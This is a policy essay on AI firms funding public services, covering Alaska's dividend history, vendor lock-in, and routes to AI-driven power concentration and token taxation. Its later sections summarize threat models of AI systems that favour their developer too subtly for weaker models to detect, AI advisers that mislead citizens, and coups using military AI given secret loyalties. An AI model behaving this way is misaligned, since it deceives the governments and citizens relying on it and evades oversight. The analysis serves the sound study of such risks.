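Public ownership of AI companies is popular in the United States, at least as a general idea. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked Americans about a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% when the question didn't name the senator and 64% when it identified him as Sanders. About 850 people answered each version, so chance may explain part of the difference.

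Most of this support was mild. Only 21% strongly supported the version that did not name Sanders, and neither version let people answer that they were unsure. Another question in the survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% chose the answer that they did not know enough to have an opinion. The questions about stock also left out who would vote the shares and how the plan might affect investment.

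In July, Verasight let 1,000 people choose any of seven AI policies. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). This is consistent with the June result, since approving of a proposal is easier than picking it from a list. The July result also suggests that people may care more about receiving some of the money than about owning the companies.

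Critics on the left worry about what the public would own. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* welcomes the bill as a start but calls the shares "a profitable, but toxic, asset", because Americans' income would depend on companies that replace workers and use huge amounts of energy. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker are more favourable, arguing in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of public shareholding overlook its civic benefits.

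Critics on the right worry about what the government would do as an owner. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* focuses on the power of the commissioners. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, made a similar complaint about Trump's purchases, telling CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but could favour companies in which it has a stake over their competitors.

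Opponents also cite property rights and the risk of discouraging investment, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Under Sanders's bill, a company with $199 million in annual AI revenue and a market value of $4 billion would owe nothing, but one more large customer could push it over the threshold and cost its owners $2 billion. Investors who expected this would pay less for shares in a young company, while established companies would already have paid the tax and could sell new shares without facing it again. The bill might therefore protect the largest AI companies from new rivals, and the public fund would profit from that protection because it would own half their shares.

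Direct regulation was more popular than public ownership in Verasight's June survey. 81% of respondents favoured giving the federal government authority to block the release of a dangerous AI system, a power it could use without owning any shares.

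## Why such arrangements are hard to undo

*Lock-in* occurs when leaving an arrangement would be so painful that it persists even when most people would prefer another. For example, voters may come to dislike living on money from a few companies and still keep the arrangement.

People will stay in a worse arrangement if the one-time cost of leaving is greater than the total gain over the years they care about. Suppose a country that depends on taxes from three automation firms would be $5 billion a year better off if it taxed more widely, because it would have fewer budget crises and could pass laws the firms disliked. If the change cost $40 billion, mostly in services cut while the new taxes got going, it would take eight years to pay for itself. People who looked less than eight years ahead would therefore keep the existing taxes.

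Now suppose the cost rises by $3 billion for every year the country waits, because tax officials retire and more families plan around their benefits.

| Years ahead that count | Total gain | Leave now, for $40 billion? | Leave in ten years, for $70 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a minister facing an election) | $15 billion | No | No |
| 10 | $50 billion | Yes | No |
| 30 | $150 billion | Yes | Yes |

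People who look ten years ahead would choose to leave the arrangement now but not in ten years, even though the alternative would be just as good then. The totals also don't show who pays, and a pensioner who loses $3,000 this year may gain nothing from a sounder budget in 2050.

### Where the cost of leaving comes from

Some spending is very hard to cut quickly. In Alaska, formulas set 48% of what state agencies spent from general funds in fiscal year 2026, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. That was $1,334 million for schools, $757 million for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and $206 million for other programmes. Legislators can change a formula, but by the time they do, schools have hired their teachers. A government that has to cut its total spending by 10% but cannot reduce half of it has to cut the other half by 20%.

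Voters also defend payments they already receive. Someone who stands to lose $1,000 a year will notice, and may vote on that issue alone. A government can sometimes avoid this opposition by letting inflation reduce the payment's value. Berman (2018) notes that Iran introduced a cash transfer worth 29% of median family income in 2011, and that inflation quickly eroded its value.

A government can lose the ability to collect other taxes. An income tax depends on employers who deduct it every payday, officials who check the returns, and people who are used to paying. If the government abolishes the tax, employers stop deducting it and new companies never learn how. A revived tax may therefore raise little in its first years, as the new property tax did in Kananga, just when the government most needs the money.

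Finally, a government can sign terms that bind its successors. In 2008 Chicago gave private investors a 75-year lease on its parking meters for about $1.15 billion, and it spent most of the money within a few years. Later city councils have had to compensate the investors when the city took metered spaces out of use. An automation firm that agreed to pay for a health service might ask for similar protection, such as a tax rate fixed for thirty years.

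### How Alaska gave up its income tax

Oil began to flow through Alaska's pipeline in 1977, and its price soared after the Iranian revolution of 1979. The state was then taxing personal incomes at rates from 3% to 14.5%, but keeping the tax seemed pointless. *The top of the waterfall* (Wohlforth, 2019), part of a newspaper opinion series on the state's finances, describes how a columnist pointed out that the expected budget surpluses were 20 times larger than the income tax revenue.

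Governor Jay Hammond wanted to keep Alaska's income tax. He predicted that people who received services without paying for them would feel less responsible for their government, and that a repealed tax would be almost impossible to bring back. In *Diapering the Devil* (Hammond, 2012), he recalls a veteran senator's warning that nearly all the legislators who had supported introducing the tax lost their seats at the next election.

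In 1980 Hammond persuaded the legislature to tax only newcomers and pay the other residents a dividend that grew with their years in the state. A judge struck down both measures, which brought back the old income tax for everyone shortly before an election. Hammond then proposed suspending the tax, so that it would return automatically when the state needed money. If the legislature repealed it instead, a majority of legislators would have to vote to bring it back.

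Alaska's legislature chose to repeal the state's personal income tax and refunded the previous year's payments, according to *1981-82, the Alaska money dam bursts* (Wohlforth, 2019). Governor Hammond approved the law in September 1980 and later called it his biggest regret. As of 2020, no other US state had ever repealed its personal income tax (Davis, 2020, *Talking Taxes in Alaska*).

### The dividend and its defenders

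Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil money. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but lets legislators spend its earnings. Governor Jay Hammond feared they would find ways to raid the fund, so he wanted to create what he called a "militant ring of dividend recipients" to protect it.

The US Supreme Court rejected a plan to pay larger dividends to longer-term residents, and in 1982 every eligible Alaskan received $1,000. Under the formula that became law, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and pays out half of that. If the fund earned $3 billion a year for five years, the state would pay out about $1.6 billion, or $2,500 to each of 630,000 people.

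Hammond's defenders proved effective. In 1999, low oil prices left a gap of about $1 billion in a $2.3 billion budget, and the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings. Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures* records that 83% said no. Major oil companies gave a third of the $552,000 that supporters spent campaigning for the proposal, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. The companies probably wanted to avoid higher taxes, since the governor had earlier proposed closing the gap partly with tax increases.

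Alaska's other large savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, fared much worse. It holds money from legal settlements with oil companies, and legislators are supposed to repay whatever they take from it. When Hammond wrote, they had spent most of the money and repaid nothing. The reserve paid no dividends, so voters had little reason to guard it. This suggests that voters who make an arrangement hard to undo may also stop politicians from wasting its money.

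### The 2016 veto and the conflict since

Oil prices crashed again in the mid-2010s. In 2016 the legislature set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Alaskans received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend law transferred the money automatically, so the governor could not veto it.

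The plaintiffs lost *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) in the Alaska Supreme Court. The state constitution forbids dedicating revenue to a special purpose in advance, and the court held that the amendment creating the Alaska Permanent Fund made an exception only for money going into it. The dividend formula that families had budgeted around for more than three decades was therefore not binding. The legislature has to approve dividends every year, and the governor can veto them.

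That made it legally easy to cut dividends, but politicians still had to answer to voters. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 governor's race after promising to restore the formula and repay the earlier cuts, which would have meant a payment of $6,700 per person. Alaska Public Media reported in *Governor signs $1,600 PFD* (2019) that the following summer he signed a dividend of $1,600 and sought another $1,400, while vetoing money for Medicaid and school construction debt.

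Attempts to restore a broad tax have not succeeded. An income tax failed in 2017. In January 2026 Dunleavy himself proposed a temporary sales tax of 4% in summer and 2% in winter that would have raised $735 million to $815 million a year. Dozens of Alaskans called in to a hearing to object, and within two weeks of introducing the bill he offered to put the tax aside, according to KTOO's *Facing opposition, Dunleavy says lawmakers should 'take more time'* (2026). Then the war with Iran raised oil prices. KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026) reports that the extra revenue eliminated an expected $500 million deficit, which removed much of the pressure for reform.

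The state eventually paid $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs. Adjusted for inflation, the $1,000 dividend of 2025 had been the smallest since 1982, according to the Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*. Alaska's long-term deficit is still around $2 billion a year. The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, voted for an income tax in 2017 but distanced himself from broad taxes during his campaign. KYUK's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins pitches himself as a changemaker in Alaska governor’s race* (2026) reports that measures like the two he favours would probably raise no more than $165 million a year.

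*Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) describes a proposal by Walker, who had halved the dividend in 2016, to end the programme with a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient. Walker did not win the governorship. With about 650,000 recipients, the buyout would have cost $6.5 billion, or roughly eight years of payments at the 2026 level. The state would have been better off after eight years, while a resident who expected $1,000 a year would have been worse off only after ten.

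Others want to make the dividend harder to change. Dunleavy proposed a constitutional amendment that would give dividends half of the state's annual draw from the fund, which would have meant about $3,200 per person. Neil Steininger, his former budget director, warned that public services would rely more on volatile oil revenue because much of the steadier investment income would go to dividends (KTOO, *Would Gov. Dunleavy’s fiscal plan solve Alaska’s long-running budget issues?*, 2026). Kreiss-Tomkins also intends to seek an amendment on the fund, according to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026), an advocacy newsletter that wants the amendment to protect the dividend.

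### What Alaskans get from the dividend

Alaskans have good reason to defend the dividend. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that the dividend has cut the number of people below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, the poverty rate is under 22% with the dividend and would be 28% without it. The effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the dividend's value.

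Alaska's dividend does not seem to discourage work much. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. They found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Recipients' spending may have created enough jobs to make up for people who chose to work less.

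Children benefit too. The economist Mouhcine Guettabi surveyed the research and found modest gains in birth weight and less obesity among three-year-olds (summarized in Saport 2019, *New ISER report*). Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) link an extra $1,000 in a baby's first months to fewer reports of maltreatment (*Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*).

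The dividend has some drawbacks. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020), in *Universal Cash and Crime*, found 10% more substance-abuse incidents and 8% less property crime in the four weeks after payment, with little change in crime over the whole year. Researchers disagree about whether the dividend increases inequality. Guettabi's survey cites evidence that it does, while Berman finds a very small reduction.

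Leaving such an arrangement means losing these benefits. Hammond argued that cutting the dividend was the worst way to close a budget gap, because it works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. A cut of $1,000 per person takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 13% of a $30,000 income but 1.3% of a $300,000 income. He also estimated that nonresidents, such as seasonal workers, would pay about 20 cents of every dollar raised by a tax instead.

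Alaska's governments have cut dividends, spent down savings and reduced services rather than tax wages. They found it easier to shrink a payment than to bring back a tax, and an automated country might likewise find it easier to cut its citizens' income from AI than to replace the companies that fund that income.

Alaska did become less dependent on oil companies in another way, by investing some of its oil revenue around the world through the Permanent Fund. In its budget for fiscal year 2027, the state expected $4.0 billion of its $6.2 billion in general revenue to come from the fund. A country could do the same with revenue from automation firms, but it would have to start saving decades before it needed the money.

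Alaska's experience may understate the problem. Like Ireland, the state could still tax wages if its politicians were willing, and it receives a great deal of federal money. A fully automated country would have few wages to tax and, in most cases, no higher level of government to send it money.

### When the funder also supplies the AI

A company that pays for public services might also run them. Suppose a benefits agency uses one developer's AI to decide claims. To change supplier, the agency would have to convert its records, connect the new system to the tax and payment offices, and check that it decides claims correctly. The agency would also need people who know how claims should be decided, and it may have dismissed them when it adopted the first system.

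The supplier can charge more because switching is expensive. Suppose a rival would do the work for $15 million a year, but moving to it would cost $30 million. Spread over a four-year contract, the move adds $7.5 million a year, so the current supplier can charge almost $22.5 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving. A low price in the first year does not prevent this, and may be meant to get the agency to commit.

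In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their models to US federal agencies at promotional prices. The price was $1 each for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and 47 cents per agency for Google's. The US government can normally end a contract at any time, and White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to seek terms that let them take their data elsewhere. An agency can therefore legally leave at short notice, but it may not be able to operate without the models.

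The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic suggests how long switching suppliers can take. The agencies that relied most on the company's models, such as the Department of Defense, had six months to phase them out, even though the government was eager to leave and had several other suppliers to choose from. Six months is short compared with a 75-year lease, but very long for a benefits agency to stop paying claims.

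Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud computing customers switched provider in a year. Some were no doubt satisfied, but the authority also blamed technical obstacles and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. The EU's Data Act limits how much notice a cloud provider can demand and phases out switching charges, but it cannot restore expertise that an agency has lost.

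Marciniak argues that the danger is greatest when people need a service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. An AI system that decided benefit claims could meet all four conditions. If its supplier also funded the benefits through gifts, a minister who wanted to replace the software would have to consider whether the supplier would keep donating. Laws may come too late to prevent this. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI rules which found that most deal with systems already in use, after developers have made design choices that are hard to reverse.

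### How governments have taken privileges back

Governments have nevertheless ended some entrenched corporate privileges. AT&T supplied most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century. The US government sued it in 1974, and in 1984 the company split off its local networks into seven regional companies. Customers kept their telephone service because the same engineers maintained the same lines under new owners. Rivals that wanted to sell long-distance calls had pressed for change, and the government did not depend on AT&T to fund its budget.

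Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947. The miners' union had campaigned for this for decades, and the miners went on working the next day under a new employer. The government paid the owners in bonds, which investors accepted because they trusted the government to collect taxes.

Iran's nationalization of its oil industry in 1951 shows what can go wrong. The British company that had run the industry withdrew its technicians, and the large oil companies refused to buy or ship Iranian oil. Exports collapsed, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. In 1954, a group of foreign companies took over the running of the industry.

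Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it soon left, but Egypt found enough replacements to keep the traffic moving. Shipping companies could not easily do without the canal, whereas oil buyers had been able to replace Iran's oil with supplies from its neighbours. Britain, France and Israel invaded, but the United States pressed them to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

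In each successful case, the government could run the service without the old owners, and customers had reason to keep using it. The government could also pay compensation or do without the company's money for a while. Iran had the legal right to take its oil but could not meet these conditions, and no foreign power protected it.

### Would full automation rule this out?

Full automation would remove one of the forces behind past reversals. British miners wanted their industry nationalized and could strike to press for it. An automated data centre has no such workforce, and few people outside the company might know how to run it.

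A government might also seize a foreign developer's local data centre and be left with costly machines and no model to run on them, a position close to Iran's in 1951. An AI model consists of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and a company can keep these encrypted or on computers abroad.

But if a government obtained the weights and the passwords, it might need fewer people than Egypt did, because the software would remain after a change of owner and AI could do much of the work of maintaining it. Even a small country could use open models as a replacement if they were good enough to run its hospitals and benefit offices. The country would still need computers, electricity and people able to judge whether the replacement worked.

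The money would be harder to replace than the software. A government that nationalized a profitable company at home could use the company's earnings to keep public services running and to compensate the former owners over time. But only a few countries host the leading developers. A country that relied on gifts from a foreign company would gain nothing by nationalizing its local office, because the profits would be elsewhere.

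## How financial dependence could lead to lasting rule by a few

A government that cannot replace its main source of money may keep holding elections that decide less and less. Researchers who study AI and the concentration of power treat such dependence as one of several routes to rule by a small group. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a case extreme only if AI helps a few people gain power, they use that power to disempower most other people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A company that paid for half of a country's hospitals might meet the first condition, but it would not meet the other two while voters could still raise its taxes.

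### Seizures of power, wealth and public understanding

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes three dynamics that could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions. They might seize power over a government, using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials they would need today. They might become so rich that they could steer existing institutions or ignore them. Or the public might lose track of what was happening, because powerful people misled it or because events moved too fast.

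Each of these dynamics makes the others easier. A group that controlled a government could award itself contracts and shape the news. Wealth buys political influence, which could help the wealthy prepare to seize power, and a confused public would be slow to resist. Fiscal dependence belongs mainly to the economic dynamic, because it could bring about the intelligence curse.

Researchers disagree about which dynamic matters most. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she gives more weight to wealth and public understanding than her colleague Tom Davidson, who has focused on coups.

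### Elections about handouts

In the scenario Hadshar described in that interview, Americans still vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates. These groups increasingly use biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so they choose candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, and campaigns are about what the state will pay. The most generous candidate wins, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people read and believe.

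Suppose one candidate offers every adult $40,000 a year and the other offers $45,000. Voters have a real choice, and the winner has a reason to keep the promise. But neither candidate will break up the companies that own the automation, because nobody who wanted to do that got onto the ballot.

Competition over payments could still hurt the owners. A third candidate might offer $60,000 and propose to pay for it with a much higher tax on profits. In this scenario, the owners must therefore either keep such candidates out or grow rich fast enough to outbid them. If profits doubled every four years, the owners could double everyone's payments in that time without giving up a larger share of their profits.

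Hadshar's written account includes another invented story, in which the US government gets both money and advice from AI companies. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and a council of officials and company executives oversees American AI development. The president wants to stop the leading company, Apex, from merging with a rival. Economic models produced for the council predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president's proposal fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology and favour the company too subtly for less advanced models to detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear that it serves the national interest.

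In this story, a council whose AI systems run on Apex's technology issues the warnings that defeat the president's proposal, so Apex does not have to threaten to leave.

### What would have to happen

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step on a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, including the failure of whatever would normally correct the problem. The catastrophes it considers include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but lose meaningful influence over the future for good. An argument for this outcome has to show that people have handed decisions to machines and also explain why they could not take those decisions back.

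Hadshar's election scenario needs at least four steps:

| Step | Observed by December 2026 | Projected | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work loses most of its value | US workers' share of output is at a record low, though their pay has risen slightly | Machines do nearly all jobs more cheaply | Whether enough work will remain for people |
| A few actors hold the gains | Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs | The owners earn very large profits for decades | Whether competition will pass the gains to customers |
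| Public payments depend on those actors' consent | Three corporate groups supply about a seventh of Irish exchequer tax | Governments have almost nobody else to tax | Whether a firm could refuse a state that can seize its property |
| The usual corrections fail | No country has lost them because of automation | Strikes and elections no longer restrain the rulers | Whether voters and rival elites would act in time |

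Suppose each of the four steps had a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all four happening would be about 13%. If the last step had only a 10% chance, the total would fall to about 2%, and it could not exceed 10% even if the first three steps were certain. These numbers are invented, but they show that evidence on wages and market shares can establish little without an explanation of why correction fails.

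The third step also depends partly on the fourth. A parliament that can pass a tax, with courts and police to enforce it, does not need the taxpayer's consent. Consent matters if those institutions have already weakened, or if the company can move its profits to where the government cannot tax them. A small country could have this second problem even with a healthy democracy. The United States is home to many of the companies, so it would probably need their consent only if its institutions had weakened.

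Hadshar gives several reasons why correction might fail. Change could come too quickly for institutions to respond. Voters might be preoccupied with a possible war, lost jobs or whether AI systems deserve rights. People worried about their income might demand larger payments and overlook the courts and oversight bodies that protect those payments. Rich people outside the ruling group might not resist either, since their own investments could make them far richer. Eventually, full automation would make strikes and uprisings ineffective.

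Her interviewer objected that almost nobody wants this outcome, and that most of today's elite don't want it either. Hadshar agreed that people would "fight tooth and nail" if they could see it coming and had no more urgent worries. Resistance therefore depends largely on how well the public understands events. The interviewer cited research by Hugo Mercier and others that found people still get most of their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many commentators feared. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly learn about the world through AI assistants, which companies could bias, but she accepted that AI could also make fact-checking cheaper and that the problem may never become severe.

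Workers could also have time to prepare. If AI replaces office workers before builders and nurses, manual work might become more valuable for a while. Hadshar sees this as a chance for workers to use their temporary leverage to strengthen institutions.

### How a coup would differ

Hadshar's election scenario does not require anyone to break the law. A coup does, and it could happen while most people still had jobs and paid tax. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar have written separately about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state. Hadshar's later article describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI systems:

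- A head of state has the systems trained to obey one person instead of the law.
- Someone at an AI company gives them a secret loyalty, which they pass on when they help train later models.
- A company or country with superior hacking skills breaks into them.

Such a coup might not need a fully automated army. Past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters persuaded everyone else that they had already won. Hadshar's interviewer pointed out that armies usually adopt technology slowly, which would leave time for checks. Hadshar worries that after a long delay, officials with little practice at vetting AI could rush to adopt it.

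Financial dependence could weaken that vetting. A defence ministry should be able to reject a supplier that will not open its models to inspection. But if that supplier paid 15% of all public revenue, the finance minister might press for a compromise. The defence ministry might also be unable to examine the models independently if only the supplier's systems were advanced enough to do it.

Financial dependence could also help a president who planned a coup. If a country depended on money from three automation firms, controlling those firms might be enough to fund the new regime.

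A company that was already getting the decisions it wanted would have less reason to attempt a coup. In the Apex story, the executives become powerful enough to take over the council but never need to.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could become dominant without a coup or a war. Davidson argues that advanced AI would let a country turn its output into chips and robots, which would act as workers and produce more output. Growth would keep speeding up, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones.

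In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ produces Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and do not trade, the smaller has reached only 100 when the larger has grown tenfold, to 600. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118 and produces 2% of their combined output.

Because countries trade, the rest of the world could grow as one large economy, and a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, but Davidson estimates that its share could rise to about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

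Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and German factories would then make the new robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enriched its own companies. Davidson thinks a country could do this only with a large, well-coordinated effort. A group that had taken power in a coup might make that effort, as might an alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states.

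A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would have to gain much more. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world holds about $400 trillion of capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Davidson originally estimated for the period after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion by then. Although he has since become more open to faster doubling, he still calls it plausible but unlikely that one company would gain a majority of the world's physical capital.

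The company would also need the government to leave it alone during those months. Davidson imagines it lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and trying to make the government rely too heavily on its services. Paying for hospitals would strengthen its position, because breaking up the company would put the hospitals' funding at risk.

Dependence on these companies could hinder a country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world. Blocking their foreign sales would reduce their profits, and a government that relied on taxes from those profits would be reluctant to do it. It might let the technology spread to protect its tax revenue.

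### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years.

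One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5 if governments and companies took no further precautions, which ranked fourth, just below the top score of 3.49. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030 in that case, or 11% with practical, cost-effective precautions. When all participants chose their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

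The 18% is not an estimate of Hadshar's scenario. The category combines rule by a few with unequal gains from AI, so an expert who expected billionaires to get much richer and one who expected the end of free elections would have rated the same item. The study also defined catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion (about a thousandth of world output) or a global collapse of democracy. And Hadshar expects many of the economic scenarios to come late in automation, perhaps well after 2030.

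The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some volunteered for the study, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. The experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with a history, such as cybercrime. The survey is weak evidence of how likely power is to become concentrated, though it is good evidence that many specialists take the possibility seriously.

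### Would a comfortable but powerless society be a catastrophe?

A country could give everyone a large income, excellent health care and plenty of free time, yet let nobody outside a small group change the government. Many people alive today would be better off there. Hadshar acknowledges that most of its citizens might live in far better material conditions than today's richest people. Rulers who felt completely safe would have less reason to censor or torture their critics. If one group controlled all advanced AI, it would not have to cut corners on safety to beat a rival, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

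However, citizens could not protect their comfort if the rulers changed their minds. If there were a 1% chance each year that the rulers would cut off the payments, the chance of this happening at least once in a century would be 63%. Voters in a democracy may face bad decisions more often, but they can reverse them. The rulers might also be worse than average from the start, since people willing to seize power may be unusually selfish or cruel.

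Even kind rulers could make mistakes that nobody else could correct. Hadshar asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A small group would also impose a narrower range of values. Many philosophers think that having a say in how one is governed matters for its own sake. Rulers who kept their own citizens comfortable might not do the same for foreigners. Hadshar points out that rich countries already give very little to poor ones, and she fears that people in poor countries could starve if their work lost its value.

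Sienicki and Sienicki would count such a society as an existential catastrophe only if the loss of influence was both extensive and permanent. They accept that deciding which kinds of influence matter is a moral judgement. Permanence is also hard to establish, because a country that has not recovered its freedom after fifty years might still do so after sixty.

Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, soldiers changed sides or rival states defeated them. AI could reduce each of these threats by preserving a ruler's aims after death, replacing the soldiers or helping one state dominate all the others. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that any regime would last forever, but thinks rule by a few would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

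Comfort would make a society ruled by a few less terrible to live in, but it is a poor reason to accept one while people still have a choice. If they kept their political power, they could vote for the same income and health care, and vote again if the payments stopped.

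## Ways of paying for services that limit the funders' power

While voters still have that power, they can decide how automation firms pay for public services. Five questions help to compare the options:

- Can the payer withdraw the money?
- Does the payer influence how the government spends it?
- Does one payer supply more than the government could replace?
- Does the regulator, or the government behind it, gain money by being lenient?
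- Do citizens have a claim they can enforce if someone tries to take the money or service away?

A chain of free clinics run by one company does badly on all five counts. The company can close them, it decides whom they treat, nobody else could quickly take over, officials have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and patients have no right to be treated.

### General taxes on profits and consumption

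A company that pays an ordinary tax on its profits gets no formal say over the budget. But it can reduce the tax by booking profits abroad, and governments often give up revenue to attract investment.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) argues that AI has almost certainly cost the American public more than it has contributed in tax. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites effective tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon, against a standard rate of 21%. Some of these breaks only delay the tax by letting companies deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. The permanent loss is therefore smaller than $75 billion.

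Ohio expected its sales tax exemption for data centres to cost $136 million in 2026, but it cost $1.6 billion, or just over 5% of the state's tax revenue, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*. The governor has paused new applications. If every state offers such an exemption, it no longer affects where companies build, and all the states lose the tax revenue.

Congress may reduce federal tax breaks for data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027, has drafted legislation that would tax data centres' gross receipts and end several of their tax advantages. The law firm Akin thinks Congress is more likely to remove tax breaks than to pass the whole package (*Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026). One narrower proposal, to stop AI data centres from deducting equipment costs early, would raise an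 estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

Consumption taxes are harder to escape because customers stay where they are, and no single payer dominates them. But they only work if people have their own money to spend.

### Token taxes

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, which developers usually price by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the value of the tokens sold, so at a rate of 10%, a developer would owe ten cents on $1 of sales. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, wherever the computers were.

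Irwin and colleagues would apply a token tax only to final consumers and exempt AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption leaves untaxed much of the automation that causes the budget problem. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with a $90 million AI service would pay no token tax.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would use a different tax base. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives in August, and it is now with two committees. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was higher, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. A company that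 runs an open-weight model itself to cut its workforce costs would owe the tax (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*).

At the starting rate of 3%, the insurer's $90 million purchase would bring in $2.7 million. If the government had been taxing the claims staff's $100 million in wages at 35%, it would lose $35 million in revenue. Replacing all of that would take a rate of about 39% on the purchase.

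Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports Casar's argument that the tax would work "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit". If it had applied to all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the company would have owed about $510 million despite an operating loss of $567 million. The tax would therefore raise money more steadily than a profit tax but be harder on a struggling developer. If competition held profit margins to 1%, developers could not absorb a 3% tax and would have to raise their prices.

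Collecting the tax depends on counting tokens honestly. A developer could under-report them, or secretly use a cheaper model than the one it had sold. Irwin and colleagues suggest three checks, each for use when the one before it fails:

1. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own count and compares it with the developer's.
2. Officials charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil.
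3. Outside auditors inspect the model itself.

The first two checks have unsolved technical problems, so an auditor today would need access to the model, which developers guard closely. Google develops models and also runs a cloud business, so it would be checking its own figures. A company that ran an open model on its own machines might avoid the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips.

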